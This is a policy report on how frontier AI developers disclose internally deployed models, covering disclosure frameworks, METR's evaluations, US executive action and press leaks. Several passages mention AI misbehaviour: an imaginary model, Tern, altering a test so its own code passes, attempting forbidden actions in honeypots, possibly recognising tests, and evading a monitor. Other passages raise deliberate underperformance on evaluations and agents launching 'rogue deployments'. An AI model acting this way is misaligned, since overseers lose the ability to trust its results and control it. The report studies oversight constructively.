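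Details about employees go into a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use a description of the company's access rules and monitoring. The guide also tells companies to consider, when redacting the public version, that a misbehaving AI system might read it too.

The guide's standard for acceptable risk is less convincing. A company only has to argue that internal use is not meaningfully riskier than publicly available AI. Each stronger public release raises that baseline, so a company could defend an increasingly dangerous internal model without improving its safeguards.

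### What to disclose, and to whom

The other April framework, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), lists questions for companies to answer. It sorts them into four categories and weighs the benefit of each against its danger.

| Category | What the company discloses | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, differences from public models, and the share of in-house computing that internal models use | Shows how risky the models are and how fast they are improving | Tips off competitors about a new model and may push them to go faster |
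| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work unsupervised, and how much of their work people review | Shows how much damage an accident could do | Reveals the company's working methods and may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, other safeguards, and attempts to defeat them | Lets outside experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or the model itself, get around the safeguards |
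| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, and how the company responds to bad behaviour | Shows who controls the models and whether staff can raise concerns | Embarrasses the company, which may then look less hard for problems |

Charnock and colleagues would handle most of these dangers by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. This works well for trade secrets and security but less well for embarrassment, because a company may fear the regulator's opinion more than the public's. Laws that cover only "any assessment" make this problem worse by rewarding companies that don't look for bad news.

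Figures on computing need different treatment because even a rough public number could alarm competitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments collect these figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Voters could then learn from the totals how much AI research was automated, without learning which company was ahead.

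The framework counts any model that does sensitive in-house work, such as AI research or safety testing, as internally deployed, even if the public can use it too. This wider definition covers a public model that is allowed to edit the company's training code. It also means a report could be mostly about models the public already knows about.

Companies would report after any significant change, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures as especially valuable for the effort involved:

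- the bad behaviour the company monitors for, and its planned response
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

They gave lower priority to how long each model has been used internally and how long the tasks it handles are. That order suits a regulator worried about accidents, but anyone measuring the gap between internal and public models would want both facts near the top.

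### A one-page sample

Suppose a company starts using an internal-only model called Tern on 4 January 2027. It sends the regulator the page below by 18 January and publishes the public lines a few weeks later. Tern and the figures are imaginary.

| Subject | Entry | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tern, in internal use since 4 January 2027; no release planned | Public |
| General ability | 189 on the Epoch Capabilities Index; the company's best public model scores 181 | Public |
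| Biggest difference | Much better than public models at finding software flaws | Public |
| Hacking tests | Broke into 7 of 10 well-defended test networks unaided; the public model managed 2 | Regulator only |
| Uses | Writes code, designs experiments and tests other models | Public |
| Independence | Works unsupervised for up to 30 hours; experts review 40% of its changes to training code | Regulator only |
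| Research computing | 55% goes to experiments that Tern designed | Regulator only, except in industry totals |
| Honeypot tests | Tried something forbidden in 6 of 2,000 | Public |
| Monitoring | An automated monitor reads every session | Public |
| Tests of the monitor | It missed 12% of planted sabotage | Regulator only |
| Incidents | Tern once altered a test so that its own code would pass; staff reversed the change | Public |
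| Access | 900 employees can use Tern, 25 can use a version without safeguards, and 8 can copy the weights | Regulator only |
| Case against the conclusion | Tern may have recognised the honeypots as tests | Public |
| Conclusion | Catastrophic risk is low under current controls; next report by 18 April | Public |

The general score is public because it gives criminals little help, and Anthropic has already published such scores for unreleased models. The hacking result is confidential because a thief would learn from it what the weights were worth.

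### How a complete report can hide a model's ability

The company could fill in every line of this report and still make it much less informative. It could replace the index score with results from two coding tests, on which Tern gets 97% and the public model 95%. Charnock and colleagues recommend two such tests but acknowledge that both may be nearly saturated, so a two-point difference could hide a very large gap in ability.

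The company could replace the hacking result with a statement that Tern is "significantly stronger than our public models in computer security". That would be true of both a model that finds ordinary bugs a little faster and one that can break into every major operating system. Or the company could omit the hacking tests and explain that the safety case relies on restricted access and constant monitoring. The guide allows this because not every report has to include every kind of evidence.

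An official reading the weakened version would know how many people use Tern, how often the monitor fails and what Tern has done wrong, but not whether Tern is two months or a year ahead of public models.

An honest company can still mislead readers because the guide lets it concentrate on its riskiest system, which may be an older model without safeguards rather than its strongest model. The company's own figures would also be too low if a model deliberately did badly on tests.

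Regulators could make the vaguest answers more precise by asking for two more facts. The first is how the internal model and the best public model from any company score on the same hard tests, with equal computing power. The second is the hardest task the internal model has finished, and how long a human expert would need to do it. New York's office can make rules under the RAISE Act, so it could try to require both.

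It would still have to take the company's word for the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to lie, because a written record can be used against them later, but accept that outsiders can't confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

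## Sending outside evaluators into the companies

Outside evaluators can learn far more about internal models than any current law requires companies to report, but the companies still control much of what the evaluators may publish. In the first of two exercises in 2026, METR tested the strongest internal models of four companies and published findings about the group as a whole. In the second, it spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't properly check that conclusion.

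### Four companies, February to March 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and the pace of progress.

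METR tested the models on eight open-ended challenges and on standard benchmarks. It based its finding about software projects lasting weeks partly on MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with Epoch AI, in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. No company had the right to approve that report, whereas under some earlier arrangements METR had needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

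Any company could also avoid bad publicity by withdrawing silently before it had approved its facts for publication. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with alarming results would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so those that stay in a voluntary exercise may look better than the industry as a whole.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions, the cuts a company makes before others may read a report. It drew attention to a cut only if it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details that did not meet that standard. METR itself sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

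It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, which is a loss for anyone trying to judge where AI stands. METR had seen the best internal models of four rivals within a single month and could probably have given an informed opinion on which was ahead.

METR also published its findings late, on 19 May, two months after the assessment period ended. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by then, so the report could not have given the public early warning of the model. Evaluators would have to report within weeks, at least to officials, to provide such warnings.

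### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

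Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this time METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to work from Anthropic's records and interviews. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable.

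The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
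| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings nearly two years' worth of progress, while at 1.1 times the pace has hardly changed. The range is so wide because the result depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how many points a model gains by solving harder tasks. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about this assumption.

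METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

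In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the training run.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. A single jump from Mythos, with no other change in pace, could still have explained the public models' scores, but the internal models' scores made a lasting change look more likely.

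Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in another system card six weeks earlier. Attentive readers could therefore have known about much of the acceleration without METR.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. The cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

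METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The published analyses are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's view that the true figure is around twofold rests partly on evidence that nobody outside can see. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. A second expert's reading would be most useful in these conditions.

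The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for policy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears on how long legislators have to act, but they can't see the detailed reasoning behind it.

An evaluator's conclusion is also more likely to spread than its caveats. In AP's summary (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's actual claim covered only well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work.

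Readers who rely on METR's judgement also need to know what might bias it. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Its openness about both is reassuring, but readers can't check whether either affected how it interpreted the hidden evidence.

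Anthropic has withheld the redacted information from legislators as well as the public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, but it accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

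The letter also said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That is weak confirmation, because the company's chief executive had been warning about the accelerating pace of AI since September. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

### Two versions of the August Risk Report

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, its own periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

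METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

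Although the public statement was not false, someone reading "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have pictured 1.4. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for the vaguer wording, since a competitor would not learn any technique from hearing "about 2" instead of "less than 2".

This factor measures something different from METR's own 1.9. The Risk Report compared research with AI's help to research without it, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's extra 0.9, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying that rate by about 1.6. METR's 1.9 is therefore compatible with Anthropic's public statement, and the private Risk Report is better evidence that the statement was uninformative.

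The wording mattered because Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, pointed out that the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

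METR's review of the previous Risk Report, from February, shows why an evaluator's reasons matter as well as its verdict. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. If it had published only its agreement, readers would have thought better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

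A review can also leave gaps in a company's disclosure unexamined. The February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to omit that evidence. Still, Anthropic has no evident duty to publish as much as it does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them, because the August edition revealed much alarming information that the company could have withheld.

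### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September 2026 that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, starts from the fact that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of people losing control of AI. Companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave like scientists, who gather new evidence and let others examine it. This would have three benefits:

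- Companies could copy each other's safety methods. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. A company would then find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

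The third benefit is most relevant to the Anthropic assessment. A careless evaluator could also have announced that progress had doubled, and without the key evidence, readers would have trouble telling its report from a careful one.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as METR could. A careful reader could not do that with the Anthropic assessment six weeks later.

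The case for secrecy is that if companies learn safety methods from each other's public documents, as Cotra's first benefit assumes, they can also learn how to speed up their research. Details of what is holding Anthropic back, for example, could show a rival where to spend its money. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument when he defended the redactions, while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check. Someone who fears a race between AI companies has good reason to take it seriously.

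The argument is much weaker for results than for methods, because a figure for the overall rate of progress gives a rival little to copy. Anthropic itself published Kaplan's figures on three unreleased models a month after METR's report. Outsiders can't tell whether the figures missing from METR's report were any more sensitive than those.

Outside evaluators also raise a security concern, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that gives software access to a model, and used up a large amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. These incidents are a reason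 to limit what evaluators store on their own computers, but they have little bearing on what evaluators should publish.

### The October terms and the White House Accord

Anthropic's newer arrangement deals with part of the security problem by bringing the evaluators inside. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices and uses company equipment. Its members are embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a company's staff, data and unreleased models. This access should let them watch a model develop during training, so they could notice a new ability long before a launch.

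*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under these terms. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On paper, that is a clear improvement for readers. An older agreement, which covered *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic block the whole review or cut any part of it. But Anthropic cut nothing from that review, then cut heavily from the acceleration assessment two weeks later. The most likely explanation is that the review drew only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the assessment drew on some of the company's most sensitive research data. More access may therefore lead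 to more redaction, unless the terms also guarantee that evaluators can publish a minimum amount of evidence.

Funding is another weak point. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but it is paying one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and its *Updates* page records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR is more financially independent than Accenture, but it still needs companies to give it access.

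Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not appear to set such standards. Anthropic's summary of the pledge mentions no minimum level of access and no duty to publish. On that wording, a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor, giving it very little access and leaving its report unpublished.

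A more useful pledge would combine the access from METR's two exercises, so that evaluators could both try the strongest models and read the company's records on them. It would also require public notice when a company starts an assessment, so that no company could withdraw from one silently. Finally, it would let at least one public official read whatever the company redacts.

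## Giving governments sight of unreleased models

As far as outsiders can tell, American and British officials see an unreleased model only when its developer chooses to show it to them, usually shortly before launch. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to give US agencies up to a month with a model before outside partners get it. That would have worked fairly well for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners six weeks after its own staff began using it. But the order gives officials no right to see a model that a company plans to keep for itself.

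### Testing by agreement

The main federal tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as late as June 2026, and the US AI Safety Institute before that. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements too.

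According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, the 2024 agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The phrase "prior to and following their public release" also presupposes a release, so a company could use a research model in-house for a year without having to show it to the centre.

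Even a model intended for release may reach testers late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers complained that they now got days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Axios doesn't say whether the federal centre gets better terms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants testing during training because "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". AI Frontiers had proposed in August 2025 that the centre start its evaluations earlier.

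Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, also relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, because no British law entitles it to see a model that a company would rather keep in-house. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published their findings. The institute is in a weaker position than CAISI because most of the models it needs to test belong to American companies, and the US government can stop those companies from sharing them.

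### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The process has four steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking skills.
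3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not create a compulsory licence. Since 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered two days would still be taking part. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen, or do a year of AI research in a month, would not count unless it was also good at hacking.

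For a model that a company plans to release, the value of the review window depends on how long the company uses the model internally first. Staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners received it, so a full 30-day review would have begun on day 12. If a company used a model for nine months before giving outsiders access, the same review would begin after about eight months of internal use.

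The White House finished the framework by its deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes it based on accounts from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. Reviewers must keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it.

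Employees would also have limited access to the model during the review, though Axios doesn't specify whose employees. If the limit applies to government staff, it protects the company's secrets. If it applies to the company's own staff, taking part would be a heavy burden on the company, since they could lose much of the use of their best model for a month.

### Models that never qualify

The America First Policy Institute calls the main gap in this arrangement the "undisclosed-models loophole". The order ties government access to a planned release, so it gives officials no access to models that a company plans to keep internal. Such a company could develop stronger hacking abilities than any agency has, and officials might not find out.

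The words "under development" might narrow the loophole. To decide whether an unfinished model counts, someone has to run the classified tests on it or at least see equivalent results, which suggests that officials would get early access. The America First Policy Institute considers the phrase unclear on whether they would, and at what stage. Even if they do, the developer has to start the process, because the order doesn't let officials ask for a model the developer hasn't mentioned.

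The August meeting made the generous reading less likely. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. Late access makes sense for checking a product, because results for an early version may not apply to the one customers get. But it is a poor way to learn what companies already have, because officials would see each model only shortly before the public does.

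The institute supports most of the administration's AI policy, so its criticism isn't partisan. Parts of its case are weak, such as the claim that "perhaps" as many as half of the researchers at top AI companies are unvetted Chinese nationals. That figure is a guess at an upper limit, but the loophole exists whoever the researchers are.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government showed in June that it could act forcefully against a model it knew about. On 12 June, after a demonstration that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person or to anyone outside the United States. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by cutting off all users, including Americans. Commerce partly lifted the controls on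 26 June, allowing chosen partners and their foreign staff to use the models, and removed the remaining controls on Fable 5 four days later.

A reportedly leaked copy of the letter named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not mention successors or equivalents. If Anthropic had finished a stronger model by 20 June, a French engineer at the company could have used it but not Fable 5, which had been on public sale two weeks earlier. This may be close to what happened, since the America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls.

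Commerce could have avoided the problem by restricting any Anthropic model at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. But officials can't enforce that rule without test results for models that only the company has seen. The company would also have to decide for itself whether the rule covered each new model.

As worded, the ban would also have shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, even if Anthropic had wanted its help. An ally whose access depends on American companies' goodwill can lose that access suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the ally or the companies.

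The controls may also have made companies less willing to volunteer information. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc" licensing system and suggested that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic. In the same month, under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). If showing officials a powerful model can lead to restrictions on it, a company has a reason to show them less, though neither case proves that companies have done so.

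### Three ways to close the loophole

The America First Policy Institute offers three remedies, all of which would cover a model once it matches or beats the company's best existing model on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. Successor models would be covered automatically, and a company could not avoid this by saying that it had no plans to release that particular version. The institute doesn't estimate the costs of its remedies, so this report infers them from what each would involve.

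| Remedy | What officials would learn | Cost to companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the voluntary framework to internal-only models | What each new best model can do in hacking, from their own tests | A secure handover for every new best model, and possibly limits on staff use during reviews | A company can decline |
| Require access | The same, from every top company | The same, with no way to refuse, and more secrets in government hands | It probably needs a new law or an existing legal power |
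| Periodic reports, such as monthly ones | Test scores, computing power used by internal models, and security weaknesses | Staff time, and the risk of a leak | Officials depend on the company's figures |

**Extending the framework** would be quickest, because agencies could do it by clarifying what "under development" means. It would help most with companies that already cooperate, and Safe Superintelligence could stay out. The trigger also needs a minimum improvement, because developers save many versions of a model during training and each may be slightly better than the last. Anthropic's best unreleased score rose by more than ten points between August and November 2026, so even a large minimum would have meant several handovers from that one company in four months.

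Requiring companies to provide access to unreleased models would give officials the most reliable information, since they could test every top company's model themselves. It would also concentrate the country's most valuable models, or at least the means to use them, within reach of several agencies. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details held in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their designs and training data.

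The institute says that the president could impose this requirement, but doesn't name a law that would allow it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration would have needed statutory authority to create a compulsory approval system. Requiring access is less demanding than requiring approval, because the company could keep using and selling the model while officials tested it. A company that objected could still challenge the president's authority in court. Congress could settle the matter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked it to make outside testing mandatory.

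**Periodic reports** are the easiest remedy, since companies already collect most of the figures for their own use. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a precedent by using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Monthly reports would miss fewer models than California's quarterly summaries, and they could cover biology and AI research long before anyone builds classified tests for those fields.

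A report would tell officials that a model exists, which they must also know for the other two remedies to work. But they can't learn from a report what the model does when an expert tests its limits. So the strongest version would combine two of the institute's ideas by requiring monthly reports from every top company and giving officials the right to test any model whose scores jump.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has argued against a larger government role. He thinks that once government enters a field directly, it tends "to want to adjust the dials", and that this is hard to reverse (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). The June controls give his warning some support, but it applies much more to a power to block models than to a duty to report them. Officials who learn about a dangerous model late may also act more crudely than those who had months to prepare. Mackenzie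 Arnold of the legal research group LawAI takes the opposite view, that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and that government needs to know more about internal use.

### What agencies keep from everyone else

Better access for agencies would not by itself inform legislators or voters. In June, officials told the federal testing centre to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. Catenaa, a small news site, reports that testing continues but the results now stay inside government. The pause removed one of the few public checks on what companies say about their own models.

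Neither the rules nor the results are public. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified. In August, The Next Web quoted an official as saying that the framework itself was not classified, but that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework that month and sued on 1 September. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

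The administration refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them from the government's index:

- the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July
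- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners before the framework was finished. The index doesn't show how many models they reviewed or whether any was internal-only. Among its grounds for withholding the framework, the government cited an exemption that applies only to classified records. Either someone classified the document after August, or the official's earlier account was wrong.

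There is a good case for some of this secrecy. Attackers could learn what to try from detailed hacking tests, and thieves could use the results for an unreleased model to judge whether it was worth stealing. Confidentiality also matters in a voluntary scheme, because a company that expects its secrets to leak will stop sharing them. A weaker argument is that a published threshold would let companies train their models to stay just below it. The order already allows officials to share their assessments with developers, who are the only people who could do this.

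None of these reasons justifies keeping the basic rules secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some test details should be classified but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model. Secrecy about the rules may even weaken the scheme. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. The secrecy is a problem for allies too. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders can't determine whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to Britain's institute.

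The argument about oversight is stronger. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release models and which customers get them first, without supervision by Congress. Protect Democracy is suing the government, and the scheme is described as voluntary in the order. But the treatment of GPT-5.6 shows that a voluntary scheme can still determine who gets a model.

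The need to keep information from foreign adversaries doesn't justify keeping it from Congress, whose members routinely receive classified briefings. But Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers in October. Before voting on any of the three remedies, a senator would want to know whether the framework already covers internal-only models. The answer may be in the seven pages that the administration has refused to release.

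## Weighing press leaks about unreleased models

Press leaks have been a good way to learn that an unreleased model exists, but a poor guide to its capabilities. Three well-known cases fit this pattern: the 2023 reports on OpenAI's Q* project, the exposure of Claude Mythos in March 2026, and an Axios report in November 2026 about models that staff thought unsafe to release. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, especially since people tend to remember the leaks that turned out to matter.

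### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and Altman returned within a week. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") could be a breakthrough towards AGI.

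The story came from two anonymous people, and Reuters had not seen the letter. Only one of them described what the model could do. That person said it solved maths problems at the level of a primary-school pupil when given vast computing resources, and that researchers were excited because they expected the method to improve. Reuters couldn't verify this.

Outsiders soon had good reason to think Q* was real. When a journalist asked Altman about it a week later, he called the story an "unfortunate leak", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q\* project*. In July 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which was known internally as Strawberry, according to Metz's *OpenAI releases o1 model with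 human-like reasoning* (2024). It was the first of the company's models that spend time reasoning before they answer.

So the researchers' optimism was justified, but the talk of a threat to humanity was misleading about what was coming. Ten months after the leak, o1 was still a preview, and an analyst quoted by GZERO Media (2024) thought its reasoning was at a very early stage.

It seems doubtful that the letter contributed to the firing. According to 9to5Mac, a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress did not influence its decision. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed former directors and read more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development.

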